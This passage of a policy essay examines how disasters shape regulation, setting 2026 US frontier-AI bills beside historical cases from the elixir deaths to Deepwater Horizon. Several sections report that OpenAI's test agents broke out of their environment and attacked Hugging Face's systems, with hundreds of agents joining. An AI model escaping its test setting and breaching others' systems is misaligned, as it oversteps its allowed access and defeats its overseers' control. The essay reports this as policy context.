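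The policy stream therefore already contained a detailed proposal when the agents attacked Hugging Face five weeks later. Similarly, Walter Jones had introduced his latest oil spill bill eight days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

### What the first bills would do

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they had developed it as part of the June package. The attack may have affected the bill's timing and publicity, but it does not explain most of its contents.

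The duties in the bill increase with a company's size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish information about the model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents such as a loss of control.
- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit.
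- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its precautions continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident would have to involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90. The company could challenge a final order in court.

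Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year to be covered.

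Broadband Breakfast points out that this bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to outsiders, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Legislators may well have wanted to let researchers provoke dangerous behaviour safely without having to report it to the government. But the test setting no longer protected anyone once the agents had reached another company's systems.

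The FRONTIER Act is a better match because it covers internal use as well as public release. Its emergency power would still have helped little in July, since nobody could have ordered OpenAI to stop an attack that OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying out. Stopping it would have required monitoring good enough to detect the attack within hours.

The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with a different group, the organisations that use agents. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced it on 9 September and cited the attack. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. A hospital or bank could use the guidelines to spot an agent behaving strangely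 on its network, but they would do much less to keep an experimental agent inside an AI company's laboratory.

### September

Political interest peaked, at least for that autumn, about two months after the attack. A researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Then, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

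President Trump rejected the idea two days later. He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Companies have sometimes supported rules because they expected competitors to suffer more, as the South Sea Company did in 1720. That motive would poorly explain support for a measure like the FRONTIER Act, which puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, but it could explain support for a weaker federal law that replaced stricter state ones.

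In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune, commerce committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the revised bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were again divided over how far to go.

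House members had little time to act before the chamber recessed until after the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Some Democrats asked him to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

Ten representatives from both parties, including Lieu and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, then wrote to the House leaders. They called the incidents "warning shots," argued that the country could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to make public, and ended the letter with "The Congress may not receive another warning shot." Johnson cancelled the last day of votes that week, so the recess began a day early.

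Eleven bills carrying most of the June package had passed the House science committee in July, but none had reached a full House vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was under another committee's jurisdiction. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said the two sides did not yet agree on the bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

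On the same day, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, but the administration did follow up. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by early December a White House task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

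The accord was the main federal response in the first five months. A president could obtain it much faster than Congress could pass a law, much as the Department of the Interior acted before Congress did after Deepwater Horizon. But the accord is easier to undo than the offshore drilling rules, which officials could change only after public notice and comment. A company that leaves the accord breaks no law, and a later president could stop asking about it.

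### Stronger bills after the election

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The result changed which side had to compromise over state laws. In June the leading proposal would have blocked many of these laws, and Trump also wanted to restrict them. By December none of the main frontier bills would override stronger state rules.

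Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. It would preempt only weaker state laws, require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Preemption, which had divided the sponsors of oil spill legislation for 14 years, could now divide the two sponsors of the leading AI bill.

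Three representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, links the bill directly to the summer's events. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while "their own models break out of test environments". The sponsors had turned the outline into a discussion draft by early December, when Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act.

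All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe how they differ:

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
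| Sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican | A Democrat | Trahan, without Obernolte so far |

The SAFE AI Act is also the only bill that would let the government limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest but criticise its timetable. The Secretary of Commerce would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed it in early 2027, companies would not have to meet most of its requirements until the second half of 2028.

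Gottheimer and Lawler introduced another bill on 10 November, which would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. The 1938 drug law had the same weakness until 1962. Understaffing at the agency would be a particular problem, since testing a frontier model thoroughly in a month may be difficult.

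Companies were also writing proposals. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Hashim warned that a weak law could use up the political opportunity for a stronger one. The worry is reasonable because policy windows rarely open, although some weak first laws, such as the 1906 drug act, were eventually replaced.

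Amodei published a more demanding outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it included independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Amodei still opposed a full pause. Representative Greg Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright.

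Democrats also disagreed about who in Congress should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, their choice for House speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint House-Senate committee, but on 1 December he lost the party leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position on the idea.

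The dispute also affects how quickly bills move. As a single bill, the June package would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. A special committee could reduce such delays if it had the power to write legislation, but the existing chairs would then have less reason to help a bill pass. In the meantime, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. As an informal group, the caucus cannot approve a bill on behalf of the House.

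### Catastrophic risk, data centres and chips

*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that 56 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This figure combines two very different concerns, since someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of uncontrollable AI could give the same answer. It therefore does not establish that AI safety had become a major election issue.

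The other election results suggest that data centres accounted for a good part of it. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict these buildings, which house the computers that run AI and use large amounts of electricity and water. Six days after the election the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from data centres' costs. In Downs's terms, this issue is easier to keep alive because the people affected know who they are and are reminded of the problem every time they pay a bill.

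Anger about data centres could still indirectly help AI safety bills by making legislators less afraid of offending technology companies. But legislators could also satisfy the demand for action on AI with rules about power lines or a law that makes data centres pay for their own electricity, neither of which would help contain an agent.

The third issue was chip exports. In late October a scandal began over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November and returned within two weeks after Trump lobbied the board. Members of both parties questioned him harshly at hearings in early December.

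The scandal appears to have drawn attention away from the July attack at least once. In *Classified briefing set to include embattled Commerce official is postponed*, Brugger reports that Cruz postponed a private Senate briefing on the Hugging Face attack and other breaches. One of the officials due to speak was under scrutiny for his part in an investigation of Megaspeed. The delay may not matter much, since a briefing could easily happen later.

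Chip restrictions also had a quicker route to becoming law than any frontier safety bill. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass in some form each year. If they passed, it would be wrong to count them as a lesson learned from the July attack, which came from an American company's own agents. Keeping chips out of China would not have prevented it.

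### How far the case fits Downs

The period before July closely resembles Downs's pre-problem stage. Specialists were alarmed and several governments had written rules, but most of the public was paying attention to other things. The summer looks like alarmed discovery, but with little of the euphoric enthusiasm that Downs expected. Some of the people who understood the technology best said publicly that they might not be able to control it. The president denied that there was a serious danger instead of promising a solution.

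Downs expected the public to recognize the costs of solving a problem only gradually, in the third stage. In 2026 the argument about costs started almost immediately, at least among politicians. Trump talked about bankruptcy, Johnson warned against haste, and senators seemed close to a bill but within a day disagreed about how far to go. The argument may have started early because AI companies were already a large part of the economy and had been lobbying on regulation for years. Downs was describing the public, though, and legislators can argue about costs while voters are still getting more worried.

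It is unknown whether the decline has begun. Carrigan could track public attention after Deepwater Horizon using repeated Gallup questions and monthly counts of newspaper articles. Similar data for AI would have to separate attention to catastrophic risk from attention to data centres and jobs. In early December, Transformer, the publication Hashim edits, released a poll that found voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown. Neither that poll nor a single exit poll can show whether attention has risen or fallen.

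The collapse of the Senate talks in September could have started a decline in interest, but the bills of November and December were stricter than those of July. New incidents and warnings from inside the companies kept renewing interest, as further tanker spills had in 1989 after *Exxon Valdez*. The election also gave the majority to a party more willing to regulate. The number of bills is a poor measure of public attention, however, because bills are easy to introduce and members who will soon control committees have good reason to do so.

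It is also too early to call the response a failure. By 4 December, about four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Congress took about eight months to pass a drug law after the elixir deaths and almost 17 months to pass an oil pollution law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Only the 1962 drug amendments, which took under three months, were clearly faster.

Like the aviation safety bills, the AI bills would lapse unless they passed by 3 January 2027. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected as their next caucus chair, wanted to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then. In the new Congress, Democrats would have 56 senators and still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor, but if Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives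 to override him.

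## When disasters lead to lasting rules

Ten disasters and near misses between 1937 and 2026 produced very different amounts of law. The outcomes below are as of early December 2026.

| Event | Harm | Time to a law | Was a proposal ready? | Main result | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | About 8 months | Yes | Companies must show a drug is safe before selling it | Tightened in 1962 |
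| Thalidomide, 1962 | Over 10,000 birth defects, nearly all abroad | Under 3 months | Yes, written mainly to lower prices | Companies must prove a drug works | The FDA now often accepts one trial instead of two |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none to health | No new law needed for most changes | In part | Stricter training, resident inspectors, evacuation plans | Over 500 regulatory staff left in 2025 |
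| Bhopal, 1984 | Thousands of deaths in India | About 2 years for disclosure, 6 for prevention | Unclear | Accident prevention rules and the Chemical Safety Board | Board unfunded until 1998, then repeatedly threatened with closure |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | About 250,000 barrels of oil | Almost 17 months | Yes | Double hulls, higher liability, a cleanup fund | Main duties remain |
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | Two huge bankruptcies after fraud | Under 8 months from the first hearing | In part | A board to oversee auditors, limits on their consulting | Audit rules relaxed for smaller and newer companies |
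| Financial crisis, 2008 | Worst global recession since the 1930s | About 2 years | In part | Stricter bank supervision, a consumer agency | Many banks released from the strictest rules in 2018 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 deaths, about 4.9 million barrels of oil | No law tightening drilling rules | Only inside the regulator | Agency split up, new rule on blowouts | Rule relaxed in 2019 and tightened in 2023; most of the split reversed in 2026 |
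| Washington midair collision, 2025 | 67 deaths | None after 22 months | Yes | Limits on helicopters near the airport | Army seeking to resume training flights |
| AI agent attacks, 2026 | A breach of another company's systems | None after four and a half months | Yes | A voluntary accord | Too early to tell |

The four fastest laws all drew on proposals that specialists or legislators had worked on for years. But a ready proposal did not guarantee a law. Oil liability bills failed to pass after several large spills in the 1970s, and Congress had drafts after both of the most recent events but passed neither into law.

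The amount of harm did not reliably predict the response. Three Mile Island hurt almost nobody but changed how reactors were supervised for decades, while Congress did not try to prevent another Bhopal until six years later, after further accidents in the United States. The response to a foreign disaster seems to have depended more on what Americans thought it implied about their own country. Americans had the same pills as thalidomide's victims and a plant like the one at Bhopal, but no reactors like Chernobyl's.

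The most durable rules were those that Congress wrote into law and that companies had to meet before selling a drug or sailing a tanker. Arrangements that depended on an official's order were easier to undo, such as the split of the offshore drilling agency and the cyber board, whose members the government removed in a single day. Both patterns have exceptions. Congress released banks from some of the Dodd-Frank Act's requirements, and nuclear plants still have resident inspectors even though the NRC introduced them without a new law.

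### The disasters that changed nothing

Ten cases are too few to show how often a disaster leads to a lasting rule, and these ten are not a representative sample. People remember the elixir because a famous law followed it. The earlier dinitrophenol poisonings are mostly mentioned as background to the elixir, and the *Argo Merchant* and Ixtoc spills are much less famous than the *Exxon Valdez*. If researchers choose their cases from the disasters everyone remembers, they will find that disasters usually change the law, whether or not that is true.

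Scholars of regulation have acknowledged the problem. In a 2007 article about the 1938 drug law, Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin complained that the link between crises and regulation was so widely accepted that it remained "virtually unexamined". Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) quote that complaint in *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, a book on regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. They acknowledge that they chose cases where some change in regulation typically followed, because they wanted to learn how regulation changes rather than whether it does.

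They also give counterexamples. Mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps produced no significant change in regulation. Conversely, Congress created a programme in 1990 to reduce acid rain without a preceding crisis. The Clean Air Act amendments that established the programme also created the Chemical Safety Board, so a single law can be only partly a response to disasters.

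To estimate how often disasters lead to lasting rules, researchers need a list of disasters compiled without regard to what followed. Few have compiled one for industrial accidents. The best evidence comes from floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards, which are numerous enough to count.

### Eighty-five countries and no visible effect

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) asked whether countries that had suffered worse natural disasters went on to improve their policies more. They used governments' ratings of their own progress under a 2005 United Nations agreement. The ratings covered 22 activities, including early warning, education and preparedness, on a scale from 1 (minor achievement) to 5 (comprehensive achievement).

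For each of 85 countries, the study subtracted the average score for 2007 to 2011 from the average for 2011 to 2015. It compared this change with the number of hazard events between 2007 and 2011 and with the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses. A flood that would be routine in Bangladesh might be a national shock elsewhere, so the study measured each country's disasters against its own long-term average.

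Sixty-three of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not generally report more. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative. The result held when Nohrstedt and colleagues accounted for national income, hazard type and each country's initial scores. Swaziland reported the largest improvement, after a period when hazards had affected fewer people than usual.

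This is good evidence that even a severe disaster does not reliably produce reform, but weaker evidence that disasters have no effect. Officials graded their own governments, and errors in their grades would make a real effect harder to detect. Four years may also be too short for reforms to pass, given how long some of the American laws took.

Another limitation is that the policy scores measured general disaster planning, so a country could rewrite its rules for one dangerous technology without affecting its score. Japan's score did not change at all, even though the country overhauled its nuclear regulation after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. That disaster was the main reason Japan's economic losses were more than three times their long-term average. Chile had also suffered exceptional losses, but it reported the second-largest improvement in the sample, so similar shocks can have very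 different results.

### The Olympics and disaster relief

Publicity may be one reason for such differences. A study of 15 extreme weather events in the United States between 2012 and 2017 found that policy change depended on a combination of factors, notably deaths and media coverage, according to Inquirer Technology's *Strong media coverage of natural disasters encourages policy change* (2020). But worse disasters attract both more coverage and more government help, so the two can rise together even if officials ignore the news.

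Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, used the Olympic Games to separate the effect of news coverage on relief from the effect of a disaster's severity. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 foreign countries from 1968 to 2002. About 10 per cent appeared on the American television networks' evening news, and 19 per cent received relief from the US government's foreign disaster office. The Olympics take up time on the news but are unrelated to how badly an earthquake has hurt people in another country. If disasters during the Olympics get less relief, the likely reason is that fewer people in America heard about them.

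A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to be on the news and 6 points less likely to receive American relief. Eisensee and Strömberg got similar results when they measured how busy the news was by the minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories. For example, a storm that reportedly killed 278 people in India in May 1999 coincided with a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not cover the storm, and its victims got no American relief. A similar storm the year before had made the news, and the American ambassador declared it a disaster two days later.

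News coverage had a large effect on relief only for some disasters. When coverage depended on what else was happening, being on the news raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, although the margin of error was wide. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because a huge earthquake will get help and most small landslides will not, whatever is on television.

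Coverage was also a bad measure of need. A drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of being on the news. The bias appears to persist in more recent data. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Media Coverage of Disasters*, examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. They found that foreign coverage after disasters was strongly related to the number of deaths and favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

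The Olympics study is the strongest evidence that attention changes government action rather than just accompanying it. But an ambassador acting alone could declare a disaster and release the first $25,000 of relief, without persuading a committee or overcoming an industry's lobbyists. Coverage can probably prompt work on a safety law in the same way, but the study doesn't show that it can get the law passed.

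### What voters reward

Relief is also unusually attractive to politicians. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in the 3,141 U.S. counties. They measured changes within each county over time so that permanent differences between counties would not distort the results.

Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share by about 0.8 percentage points, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection or earthquake planning, had no significant effect on the vote. In line with these incentives, the government went from spending 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before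 the 2004 election.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevented:

- A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105 per cent.
- Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so this saved about $49.4 million.
- The extra spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within one term.
- Flood defences continue to work after that, though they wear out. Allowing for 6 per cent depreciation and 4 per cent interest a year, the total came to about $15.

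The popular $15 figure is less exact than it looks. The margin of error on the first step of the calculation alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, so if officials had already picked the best ones, the next dollar would save less. Still, even $3 would be a good return, so the conclusion that the government was spending too little on preparedness does not depend on the exact number.

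Survey evidence casts doubt on the claim that voters care only about relief. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports surveys of 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Prevention also had majority support among Republicans and people who distrusted the government.

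Gilens and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to re-elect an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention increased support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Gilens and colleagues suggest that real voters fail to reward prevention because they rarely hear about it. Politicians may then assume nobody wants it, and publicise it even less.

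Survey respondents can support prevention without having to pay for it, so the researchers also looked at real votes. They found 11 measures on disaster prevention that state legislatures put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all measures referred this way. With only 11 measures, one more defeat would have erased this difference. Still, the results show that voters are willing to pay for prevention when asked directly.

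The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted with whatever they already knew, while Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done. If Gilens and colleagues are right, safety rules have more public support than election results suggest, but politicians get little credit for them unless something draws voters' attention to the rules. Disasters do this very effectively, but only after the harm has occurred.

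### Many small changes and a few enormous ones

Baumgartner and Jones avoided the problem of famous cases in another way, by measuring every change in a whole field. With colleagues, they tracked the yearly change in spending authority for each category of the American federal budget after the Second World War, adjusted for inflation. Most changes were tiny, a few were enormous, and moderate changes were less common than in a bell curve. They later found a similar pattern in several other democracies.

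The budget data suggest that governments mostly ignore new information and then occasionally overcompensate for having ignored it. If they responded to each problem in proportion to its size, moderate changes would be common, because moderate problems are. This pattern also means that planners can't safely ignore very large changes. In a distribution like the budget's, changes more than five standard deviations from the average are rare but will happen sooner or later, whereas on a bell curve they would occur less than once in a million observations.

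These data cannot show how many of the jumps in spending followed disasters, because wars, elections and new programmes also change budgets. The data can also miss new safety rules, because requiring a drug company to prove that its product works costs the government relatively little.

But the pattern helps explain the results from the 85 countries. If most disasters change almost nothing and a few change a great deal, the average effect will be small, and a study covering only a few years may miss the rare large responses.

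### How both kinds of evidence can be right

The case histories and the statistics can both be correct, because the histories start with laws and the statistics start with accidents. A hypothetical country might have 1,000 serious accidents in 50 years and pass 25 major safety laws, 20 of them because of an accident. A historian of the laws would find that 80 per cent came from accidents, while a statistician who started with the accidents would find that only 2 per cent led to a law.

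The example also shows why timing alone is not enough to connect a law to a disaster. With 20 serious accidents a year, every law will follow one within weeks or months. Case histories are much better evidence because they can show what a disaster changed, as with thalidomide and Kefauver's stalled drug bill.

The evidence suggests that a disaster creates an opportunity for new rules when it gets a lot of attention, and that the size of the harm matters partly because it affects how much attention there is. A lasting rule is then more likely if someone has already written a workable proposal and its opponents can accept a compromise. Nohrstedt and colleagues likewise suggest that the effect of public attention depends on how polarised the issue is, though they did not test this.

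Some of these conditions are better supported than others. A good natural experiment has separated the effect of attention from the effect of severity, but only for foreign relief. The evidence that a ready proposal and an acceptable compromise matter comes from case histories, including the contrast between *Exxon Valdez* and Deepwater Horizon. Nobody has yet tested this against a complete list of industrial accidents by recording which ones had a bill waiting and which ones led to laws.

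### Telling learning from gesture

A new law or agency can also be mostly for show. The historian Edward Balleisen, one of the editors of *Policy Shock*, distinguished "significant" from "cosmetic" change in a 2014 talk, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, given while the project was under way. He said significant change depends on how much effort government had already put into reforms that were blocked, how severe the harm was, and whether there were clear villains and victims. It also depends on whether people see the crisis as relevant to themselves, whether someone tells a persuasive story about its causes, and whether similar crises follow.

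Most of this fits the American cases well. The main exception is the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which caused severe harm and had victims and an obvious villain but led to little legislation.

According to Balleisen, repeated crises can help by increasing the pressure to act and by giving people time to improve their ideas. Repetition also seems to increase attention rather than exhaust it, at least in television news over a few days. Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were about 7 per cent more likely to cover a disaster if they had just covered one of the same type on another continent.

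Balleisen also warned that the whole process often takes a decade or more, because it is hard to establish causes and write policies. In 2014 he asked, without answering, whether Deepwater Horizon had produced only limited or cosmetic change. The government issued the main rule on preventing blowouts in 2016 and weakened it in 2019, so someone judging the response could reasonably have reached a different conclusion in each of those three years.

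His advice suggests an earlier test: whether policymakers investigated the causes before choosing a remedy, considered all the options and the new risks each might create, and planned to review the result. The decision to split up the offshore drilling agency does badly on this test because the interior secretary made it about eight months before the commission published its findings. The reforms after Three Mile Island do much better because they dealt with causes that investigators had identified.

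## Whether learning from disasters can work when the first may be irreversible

After each of the ten events from 1937 to 2026, governments could still investigate what had gone wrong and change the rules. Some AI catastrophes might not leave that possibility. The argument against relying on crises to regulate frontier AI has three steps:

1. Crisis-driven policymaking needs a disaster that society survives and can still correct.
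2. Some AI catastrophes might allow neither, because they would kill everyone or permanently take away people's ability to change course.
3. Crisis-driven policymaking therefore fails for those catastrophes.

The first step is nearly true by definition, so most of the disagreement is about the second. Even if the conclusion is right, governments could still regulate biased hiring software or faulty medical programs by correcting mistakes as they appear.

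The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Existential Risks* (2002). He classified risks by how many people they threaten and by whether they are endurable, meaning that people can recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, meaning that people are destroyed or permanently crippled. He defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal. One of his examples was a superintelligent machine whose makers had mistakenly given it destructive goals.

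Bostrom argued that people's attitudes to danger come from long experience with endurable disasters, such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. He thought the approach of "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" was unworkable for existential risks. He also suspected that people would find these risks hard to take seriously because they had never witnessed an existential disaster.

Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, but people can sometimes learn from smaller failures that come first. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without nuclear war, and the next year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line between their governments. The argument against relying on disasters for lessons is therefore strongest for dangers that give no useful warning.

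Bostrom's approach also makes it hard to know where precaution should stop. He counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some scientists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but they could not be sure at the time. If every danger that nobody has ruled out deserves preventive action, the list could be endless.

### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

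The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against this kind of precaution for years. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Wildavsky (1979) objected to the demand for "No trials without guarantees against error". People who must know how something will turn out before they try it can't try anything new. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

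In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky contrasted two strategies. Anticipation means preventing harm before it happens, and resilience means learning from harm and recovering in better shape. He thought resilience was usually better.

His first reason was that foresight is poor. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, argues that a government that wants to prevent harm has to know what will happen, how likely it is, and which remedy would work without making things worse. A resilient society needs much less prediction, because wealth, knowledge and capable organisations are useful against dangers nobody expected. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse supports him. Planning had not prevented a flaw in how operators responded to a stuck valve, and running the reactor exposed it.

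His second reason was that caution also harms people. The patients Peltzman described, who died because nobody had developed the right drug, are one example. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate by Peter Huber that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk for a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. This estimate depends on how much of the link between income and health is causal, but a rule that makes a country poorer can plausibly cause deaths. The same reasoning applies to AI if delaying it holds back medical research.

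In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay that covers Wildavsky's book, Short (1990) agreed with him that people must take some risks early to be safer later. But he rejected Wildavsky's inference that, because society keeps getting safer, the benefits of new technologies must outweigh their dangers. Some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. Short also worried that damage to the natural world might become irreversible.

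A long record of recovering from disasters is especially weak evidence about irreversible dangers, because any society that can look back at its record has survived so far, however lucky it was.

### The exceptions Wildavsky allowed

Wildavsky recommended trial and error for only some dangers. In the 1979 letter he wrote that society should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they occurred, since relying on resilience alone would overload it. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) described a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. People in that situation would have to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover".

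According to Short, Wildavsky's 1988 book made the case for anticipation when people could predict change well and knew what to do about it. If they lacked either kind of knowledge, Wildavsky favoured more resilience, because precautions might do more harm than good.

For frontier AI, these two tests conflict. The possible harm is severe enough to justify prevention, but nobody can reliably predict which model will be dangerous or which safeguard will work. Severity should count for more, because a society cannot recover from its own destruction. This uncertainty is still a good reason to prefer precautions that would help against many dangers, such as monitoring powerful systems, over detailed rules based on one prediction.

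Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" also fits AI badly. He argued that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail. Every other airline, for example, learns something from an airline crash. Short points out that backup parts protect a system only if they fail independently. Copies of one AI model share flaws, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack in July 2026. Errors on that scale are larger than the small dangers from which Wildavsky wanted people to learn.

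### Paying to keep options open

In his letter, Wildavsky also considered the suggestion that people should be conservative about the worst risks. He thought this extra caution would count the same thing twice, because a proper risk assessment already weighs how awful each outcome would be by how likely it is.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions that cannot be undone in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, as did Claude Henry in separate work. They found that if people expect to learn more later, a choice that keeps both possibilities open has extra value, now called option value, even for someone who does not particularly dislike risk.

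Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam worth $100 million. The valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or $180 million if left alone, so its expected value is $90 million and the dam looks like the better choice. But if the government could learn the valley's true value by waiting a year, it would build the dam in the first case and keep the valley in the second, for an average of $140 million. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than $40 million.

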